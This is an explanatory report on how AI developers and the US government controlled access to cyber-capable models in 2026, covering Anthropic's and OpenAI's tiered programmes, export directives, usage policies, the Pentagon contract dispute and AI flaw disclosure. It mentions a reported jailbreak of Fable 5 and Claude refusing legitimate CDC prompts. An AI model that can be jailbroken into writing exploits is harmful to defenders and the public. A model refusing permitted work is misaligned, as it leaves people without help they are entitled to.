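Anthropic began with a much smaller and less open arrangement. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plans to release the model generally.

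The announcement included no admission criteria for companies. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. Access for everyone else was "invitation-only", according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the vendor WaveSpeed.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, each of which had to meet its security requirements. About a week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. This let Anthropic sell its best model's general abilities widely while keeping the riskiest ones for customers it had checked.

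That arrangement still excluded many defenders. In October Anthropic opened the three tiers to applications and moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. By December every tier included Mythos models, so a bug bounty hunter who passed the checks could use a class of model that Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations in April.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. OpenAI expanded it in August 2026, when many defenders were complaining of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had slowed work on Astra because of its advances in coding and cybersecurity, as Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports.

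The table shows what each tier unlocked in late November. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer cybersecurity requests but can still refuse some.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Normal refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
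| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after a further approval |

Astra was on general sale, and OpenAI restricted only its looser setting. Blue approval did not change how Astra handled requests, although OpenAI was working to extend the looser setting to Blue customers. Individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher who passed OpenAI's checks could get fewer refusals from Sol but could not use Astra's looser setting.

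According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form and the identity-checking firm Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then decides for itself whether the company is eligible. Individuals must verify their identity and need a physical security key. An administrator must also switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, so that approval doesn't accidentally loosen the model's restrictions for the whole company.

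OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't list the evidence that would qualify an applicant. The ecosystem factor probably favours large security companies over small ones. A small firm that sells security services to outsiders would also have to look at a separate partner programme, because OpenAI excludes such work from ordinary Daybreak access.

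### The directive of June 12

In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use some of these models. On June 12, days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

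Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic usually checks where a customer is located and who controls it, but an internet address suggesting that a programmer is in Seattle doesn't show whether she is Canadian.

The reasons for the order are disputed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that a jailbreak had prompted the order. By its account, the method was essentially to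 ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

Public reporting cited by Mayer Brown describes something worse, a bypass that gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits for them. If that reporting is right, the government had good reason to act, though a ban on every foreign national was still very broad. The shutdown achieved little if Anthropic's account is right, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, so its account is hard for outsiders to check.

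The legal basis was also new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had held for years in advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers.

On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable despite its stricter safeguards, but it was open to the public, whereas Mythos went to a short list of known organisations. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so nobody had to sort users by nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

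The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after an absence of nearly three weeks.

If Brackwater had built its assistant on Fable 5, the assistant would have stopped working that Friday without notice. Anthropic's other models kept running, so the firm could have switched to one of them if it had tested the change beforehand. It would have been unlikely to get compensation. Suppliers' standard terms often excuse them when a government order stops the service, and customers usually still have to pay, according to Solicitors Journal (2026).

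### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI faced a milder version of this in the same month. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI put it more softly in public, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from informing the government as a courtesy to letting it veto partners.

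An executive order of June 2 had set up a nominally voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to new models. But after OpenAI told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed unless more agencies agreed. Two weeks earlier Lutnick had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had strong reason to comply.

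Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the preview was limited to the United States. OpenAI called this a short-term step and hoped for a wider release within weeks. By November, it offered customers without Daybreak approval GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family, with standard safeguards.

### What selective access achieves

Anthropic's main argument for Glasswing was that other developers would soon have models as good at hacking, and some might be less careful with them. Giving defenders the model first would let them fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. The prediction about other developers gained support less than three months later, when OpenAI and the US administration considered GPT-5.6 comparable to Mythos, according to a CNN source cited in Nairametrics' *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access*.

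According to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. This is good evidence that the model helps defenders find flaws, but weaker evidence that they got ahead of attackers, because the figure counts only discoveries, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

Approval also makes misuse easier to trace. If an attack appears to come from a Red Team account, Anthropic normally has a verified company, a named testing team of at most 75 people and a month of records. Anthropic believes Alibaba created 25,000 fake accounts. Requiring a photo ID or business registration for each one would have made that campaign much more expensive. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login can still get through, so approval mainly makes attacks harder and the investigations afterwards shorter.

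These benefits are real, but restricted access disadvantages whoever is left out. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies. Anthropic can reply that these companies maintain the software most people use, and that one repair in a popular browser protects millions, so a company's size is a fair guide to where a fix does most good. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes.

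That is a better reason for choosing the first partners than for keeping smaller competitors waiting. A security company with early access can find flaws that its competitors miss, and may win clients from them. Six months after the first invitations, the October rules reduced this advantage by giving small testing firms a way to qualify.

Foreign defenders have a stronger complaint. A hospital in Lyon may run the same operating system as one in Ohio and benefit when an American company repairs it, but nobody in America will check the Lyon hospital's own software. Anthropic's June 2 expansion reached more than fifteen countries, and the *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The directive ten days later did not cover Mythos Preview,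 the model they had received, but it barred every foreign defender from the newer Mythos 5. Access was partly restored on June 26, but only for American organisations.

OpenAI made the same complaint about its own preview. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, it argued that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default because such access keeps tools from defenders and international partners. The government would reply that a hostile intelligence service can reach an account abroad more easily. That worry is fair for some countries, but it is a poor reason to refuse a French hospital. By October Anthropic was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad.

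Solicitors Journal compares the directive with the American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed once good encryption was freely available around the world, and they put American companies at a disadvantage. Controls on AI models may last longer because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can cut off a customer. They will weaken if freely downloadable models catch up, and refused customers abroad have a strong reason to use those models.

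### The procedure in December 2026

By early December, no federal law required developers to get the government's approval for each customer. According to Tam's *United States*, published in November, the government's review of new models was still formally voluntary, and bills to require evaluation before release had not passed. Developers ran their own approval programmes, with the exception of Anthropic's Specialized Access, where the company reviews every applicant "in collaboration with the US government". The published rules leave open whether the government can veto an applicant.

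The government's standard for reviewing models remained secret. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final text was close, but that outsiders could not tell which models it would cover or how voluntary it would be. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September the large developers had seen the framework but most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right asked the government to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it limited the sharing of models with foreign governments.

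It makes sense to keep some of this secret, because a developer that had the exact hacking tests could train its model to pass them, and an impostor could use a detailed checklist to forge an application. Neither reason applies to the list of models covered, the length of a review or the grounds for refusal. Anthropic lists the evidence that qualifies applicants for its Red Team tier and still verifies what they submit, so a government could do something similar.

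Brad Carson, who heads the AI safety group Public First, accepted that the government may recall a dangerous model but called its handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", according to Nairametrics. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a transparent and fair process. Anthropic says it stated this position publicly before the order. If so, its consistency makes the position more credible.

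The newest federal arrangement is the administration's voluntary AI accord, whose signers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At a December 3 meeting with the administration, the signers agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announced milestones don't include a procedure for approving customers or a way for refused customers to appeal.

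## What customers may do with a model

A customer that passes every check on location, ownership and identity still has to follow the usage policy. Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026. It restricts particular uses without excluding any industry, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude to schedule staff holidays but not to design a fuse.

### Bans for everyone

Anthropic groups its bans under fifteen headings. Some bans cover a whole subject, while others depend on whether someone gave permission, whether the user means to deceive anyone, or what the user wants the answer for.

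The weapons ban comes closest to an outright prohibition. Users may not design, produce or test weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or mount weapons on drones. A state licence makes no difference, so an engineer at a lawful rifle maker can't use Claude to improve a trigger. But Anthropic forbids only illegal weapons sales, so a licensed gun shop can have Claude write an advert. This would have broken the June 2024 version of the policy, which also banned marketing weapons.

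Anthropic bans sexually explicit content with no exception for fiction, so a romance novelist may not use its models to write sex scenes. It forbids sexualising anyone under 18 even in role-play and reports any child abuse material it detects to the authorities.

Customers may use Claude to test the security of a system only if they own it or have the owner's permission. Brackwater may ask Claude to look for flaws in its own email server, or in a system whose owner runs a bug bounty that covers the test, but not in a competitor's server without permission. If Anthropic's classifiers block permitted work, the firm has to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

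The surveillance rules depend on consent and purpose. Nobody may use Claude to track a person's location, online activity, communications or associations without her consent, and the ban covers old records as well as live monitoring. Suppose a landlord suspects a tenant of subletting and asks Brackwater's assistant to search a year of her posts for signs of a lodger. The request appears to break the policy even if the posts are public. Counting how many tenants in Leeds mention subletting would be allowed, because Anthropic exempts aggregated analysis. It also exempts content moderation, journalism and fraud checks that a customer has agreed to, unless they serve a forbidden purpose. Under the same heading, the policy bans facial recognition, predictive policing, "battlefield management" and any use of Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest.

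Several headings cover deception, including disinformation, fake campaigns, election interference and fraud. A letting agent may ask for an advert that praises its service, but not for ten reviews from invented tenants. The current text also forbids setting up supposedly independent websites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims.

The remaining headings cover violence and hatred, attacks on infrastructure, breaches of privacy, self-harm and harassment, illegal activity, and abuse of Anthropic's platform. The heading on cruelty includes sustained and needless abuse of Anthropic's models. A catch-all rule bans any breach of the law that applies to the user, so whether a request violates the contract can depend on the country.

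Some of this wording is very broad. Users may not "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence, so a crime writer has to guess whether a detective's joke about a corpse counts as trivializing it. Broad terms let Anthropic act against harms it didn't foresee, but they also make it hard for a suspended customer to work out what it did wrong, as Belo found.

### Extra duties for high-risk uses

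Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas: law, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status, including immigration. If Claude recommends something about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The individual must also be told that AI was involved, but need not be told which model.

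Suppose a tenant asks whether she may stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. If Brackwater's assistant drafts a general explanation of the law on repairs, no extra duty applies. If it tells her she may withhold June's rent, it is advising an individual on her legal rights, and someone with training or experience in housing law has to check the draft. The clerk who normally approves replies probably doesn't qualify. The two drafts differ by only one sentence, so Brackwater would be wise to stop the assistant from answering such questions at all.

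Anthropic waives its human review requirement for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. Where the law allows, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without a human check, but if Claude proposes to pay only 80% of the claim, a qualified person must review it first. The exception is sensible because a wrongly refused claimant usually suffers more than an insurer that wrongly pays a claim.

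The current version also covers machines that act on Claude's output without human approval, such as vehicles, factory presses and drug pumps. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. A machine that loses its connection to Anthropic must stop or hold a safe state. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a controller that doesn't depend on the model.

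Anthropic can enforce these duties only weakly. It may see from its traffic that Claude ranked forty rental applicants, but it can't see whether a qualified person read the ranking or clicked "approve" forty times without reading it.

### What changed after 2024

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a revision, effective September 15, 2025, that gave hacking its own section. The 2024 policy had covered hacking in two lines under the heading on privacy. Anthropic explained that its models now powered coding agents, which could be used to write malware and mount attacks at scale. It also published separate guidance with examples of what agents may not do.

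Anthropic's rules on politics became much looser. In 2024 they banned all lobbying and any advocacy for a candidate, party or issue. A tenants' union, for example, was not allowed to ask Claude for a letter urging an MP to support rent reform. Users complained that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and ordinary political writing. The 2025 revision therefore banned only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns. The current policy's section on elections no longer mentions targeting. It forbids, among other things, impersonating candidates, spreading false voting information, and sending automated messages that hide their artificial origin.

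The new rule is fairer to honest users but harder to enforce. A classifier can detect a campaign letter quite easily, but it often can't determine whether the letter's claims are true or whether the sender is who he claims to be. Anthropic accepted this drawback while still describing AI's influence on elections as a prominent risk.

Anthropic said that the 2025 revision only clarified its existing position on policing. One surveillance rule is narrower than it was in 2024, when it banned all scoring of people's trustworthiness. The current text bans such scoring only "without notification or their consent". A lettings company that openly scores its tenants may now comply with that clause, but the housing duties apply once it uses the score to rank applicants.

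In 2025 Anthropic limited the high-risk duties to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. The current version of its policy now applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. It drops automated journalism, which was on the 2024 list.

### How the main developers compare

Usage policies differed widely before these revisions. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), the researcher Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. He found that developers alone decided what counted as acceptable and rarely enforced their rules transparently. He also warned that these differences could cause trouble for firms that build on several models, because one developer may forbid a use that another allows.

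The table compares five developers' policies. OpenAI has revised its policy since the version shown, and Google, xAI and Meta may have too.

| Developer and version | Weapons | Cyber work | Surveillance | Political persuasion | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans designing, making or testing weapons | Bans attacks and searches for flaws without the owner's permission | Bans tracking people without consent | Bans deception but not honest campaigning | Bans all explicit content |
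| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans developing, buying or using weapons | Bans malicious or abusive activity | Bans face databases without consent and live biometric identification in public for police | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content |
| Google, December 2024 | No separate rule, but bans illegal goods and violence | Bans malware and phishing | Bans tracking people without consent | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes | Bans pornography |
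| xAI, January 2025 | Bans biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction | Bans unauthorised access to systems | General privacy rule only | No separate rule | Bans pornographic depictions of real people |
| Meta, Llama 4 licence, April 2025 | Bans military use and weapon development | Bans malicious code | Bans espionage and collecting sensitive data without the right to | Bans disinformation | Bans sexual solicitation |

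All five also ban sexual material involving children. They differ most on politics and adult content. OpenAI's 2025 policy kept the kind of campaign ban that Anthropic dropped that year. A novelist who uses a model to write a sexually explicit scene breaks Anthropic's policy, while xAI's doesn't forbid such a scene between fictional adults.

A short policy can still be strict. Google's policy has no weapons clause, but using a model to build a bomb would still break its rules on violence and illegal activity. Google also reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, which gives users flexibility but makes its decisions harder to predict.

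### Bans on downloadable models

Meta's row differs from the others because it comes from a licence for downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. With a hosted service, the developer runs the model and can usually check requests, block answers and close customers' accounts.

A developer that has released a model's weights has none of these powers over people who run the model themselves. Suppose a criminal downloads Llama 4 and uses it to write malware. Meta doesn't receive his prompts, so its classifiers can't block them. He can also retrain the model on a few hundred examples to remove its refusals. Meta can end his licence, but his copy of the model will still work.

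To enforce its licence's ban on writing malware, Meta would have to learn about the breach, identify the user and sue. The user may also have got the model's weights from a friend and never accepted the licence. In that case the contract normally wouldn't bind him, and lawyers dispute whether copyright protects weights. The licence mainly restrains users such as banks and hospitals, which have lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, and which were already the least likely to write malware.

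Hosting a model doesn't always give its developer more control than a contract does. When Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military, it couldn't see the prompts or switch the model off, so it had to rely on the contract.

### Exceptions for the US government

The clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for government customers dates from June 2024 or earlier. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

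By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers included large exceptions that allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

For a long time the Pentagon did not object to these two limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

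### The demand for all lawful uses

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

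Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to give up.

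Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk and said that no business working with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

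The formal designation came on March 3. In the memorandum behind it, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The morning after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and published three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also planned to keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

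The published weapons clause was narrower than the slogan, barring OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in Pentagon policy would not loosen the clause. After criticism, the company added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

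In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". His judgement deserves some discount because he had just lost the contract to a rival. If OpenAI really runs the filters, it can block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic's clause only let it complain about one if it ever found out. How much this helps depends on how OpenAI interprets its limits in borderline operations, and outsiders are unlikely to see that.

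### The arguments

The government's argument can be put in three premises:

1. Officials answer to the president and the voters for how the country fights, and company executives do not.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. The law already forbids the abuses that Anthropic fears, so its limits add no needed protection.

It concludes that the Pentagon should buy only from suppliers who allow every lawful use. Anthropic's argument has different premises:

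1. Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and its developer is well placed to know that.
2. Existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.
3. A supplier may refuse to sell for a particular purpose, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

From these it follows that Anthropic can keep its two limits without making any military decision.

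Amodei, writing for Anthropic, agreed with the government that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. The two sides disagree over whether a limit on use amounts to a veto. Ordinarily it doesn't. A company that refuses to sell trucks for carrying prisoners leaves the army free to buy other trucks, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

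The government's case is stronger when there is no time to switch vendors. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or condition critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the worry about a veto was reasonable, because an officer might have to wait for the company's approval during a missile attack.

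Whether Anthropic's limit was an ordinary contract term depends on what could stop Claude from working. The contract couldn't, because Anthropic had no access to the deployed model and no way to shut it down. However, a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse one in the middle of an operation. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. The episode is evidence that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it has little bearing on the two contractual limits, and the Pentagon could test each new model for refusals before using it.

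The government's argument is weakest in the third dispute, which is over existing law. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes restrict spying on Americans, but agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A person would need years to connect millions of such records, while a model could do it cheaply, and no statute clearly forbids the result. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

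The premise is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the government's case. If the law already forbade everything on Anthropic's list, the Pentagon could have accepted the two limits without giving up any lawful operation. It could still fairly object to a private company interpreting the law, but that is a narrower concern than losing the ability to fight. Anthropic's first premise, that Claude was unreliable in 2026, justifies only a temporary limit, since a later model might be reliable enough. The surveillance limit doesn't have this problem, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier.

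Even if every premise of the government's argument is true, the argument supports only buying from another supplier. To justify labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon needed to show that the company's products posed the kind of danger the law describes.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9, 2026. The statutes' definitions overlap, but a few words in them were decisive.

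| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
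| Result | Designation struck down, August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts control military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

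In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a final judgment mostly in Anthropic's favour. She held that section 3252 targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on a contract term. She also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

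She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She cited Michael's friendly email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. According to MeriTalk, the judgment left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

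A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of section 4713 when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, a supplier's reasons for restricting its product don't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had not acted with hostile intent. It also allowed the Pentagon to make a "clean break" with Claude instead of slowly reviewing each system that used it.

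Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority relied partly on Claude's refusals at a government agency and on a report that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin had examined similar evidence and considered it much weaker. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude while talking to a contractor, nobody had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable and gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt on national security, which helps explain the different result.

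Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and thought it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise exclude any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that could count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, including the government. The example is persuasive, since nearly every online service has that power.

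The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but harder to reconcile on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time, including Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Both findings may be partly right, because the refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude but not why companies that supply it with boots had to do the same.

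The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain, but the wider boycott has no legal basis. The ban covers products that contractors use "as part of the performance" of a federal contract, and it is unclear whether that includes a payroll program that contains Claude. Some firms may remove Claude everywhere to be safe, which would partly recreate the boycott without an order.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive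 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

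## What counts as a bug in an AI system

Usage policies deal with customers who misbehave. When the system itself goes wrong, its developer has to decide whether the failure is a bug.

Suppose Brackwater's assistant puts one tenant's phone number in a reply to another, invents a clause in a tenancy agreement, and insults a tenant who provoked it. Almost any security team would call the phone number leak a bug, but companies and researchers disagree about whether the other two are bugs.

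### Two views of AI flaws

On one view, a flaw is a bug only if it breaks a security goal by letting someone read, alter or block something they shouldn't, whatever method they use. An attacker might get someone's phone number by typing a database command into a web form (SQL injection) or by writing a sentence that gets the assistant to reveal it. The same data leaks either way, so the company has the same reason to fix the flaw. Grotto and Dempsey (2021) took a similar approach in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, which proposed applying the existing policies for software flaws to machine learning.

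The CVE catalogue has traditionally defined a vulnerability in the same way, by the security goal at stake. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit this definition. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, record the related point that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. By that reasoning, the bug that leaked the phone number would be in Brackwater's assistant, which had access to the number, and not in Claude. NVIDIA has an interest in keeping models out of the catalogue, because it releases its own and would have fewer flaws to publish.

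Security goals are also harder to apply to a model than to a database. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two early cases. A flaw that helped outsiders build a copy of Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number. A flaw in Cylance's malware detector seems at least as dangerous, but it led to an official warning without a CVE number.

Cattell and colleagues take the other view, that AI flaws are a new kind of problem and need their own rules. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This includes bias, which harms people without breaking any security goal. They also point out that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single wrong answer may prove nothing, and a reporter may need statistics to show that a problem is real. Repairs differ too, since a faulty model may need retraining,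 a new design or a narrower purpose.

Cattell and colleagues' definition gives the developer a lot of power, because the developer writes the intent and scope. If Anthropic documented Claude as a system that sometimes invents facts, the invented tenancy clause would no longer be unexpected. They try to prevent this by having common but unforeseen uses added to the scope and having an independent panel handle disputes.

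Longpre, Zhu and colleagues define a flaw more broadly still in *FLARE-AI* (2026), as anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that their scope was often ambiguous even after a careful reading. Google, for instance, defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three of them in its bounty. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a researcher who found a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in a different form for each.

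They propose a single form that accepts every kind of flaw and can send the report to several organisations at once. It sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which is often illegal to possess even as evidence. A form this open will attract many weak complaints, and "implicit policy" could cover almost anything a user dislikes. However, accepting a report doesn't commit a developer to paying for it. A company can use security goals to decide what it pays for and still want to hear about the invented clause.

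### A study of 264 vendors

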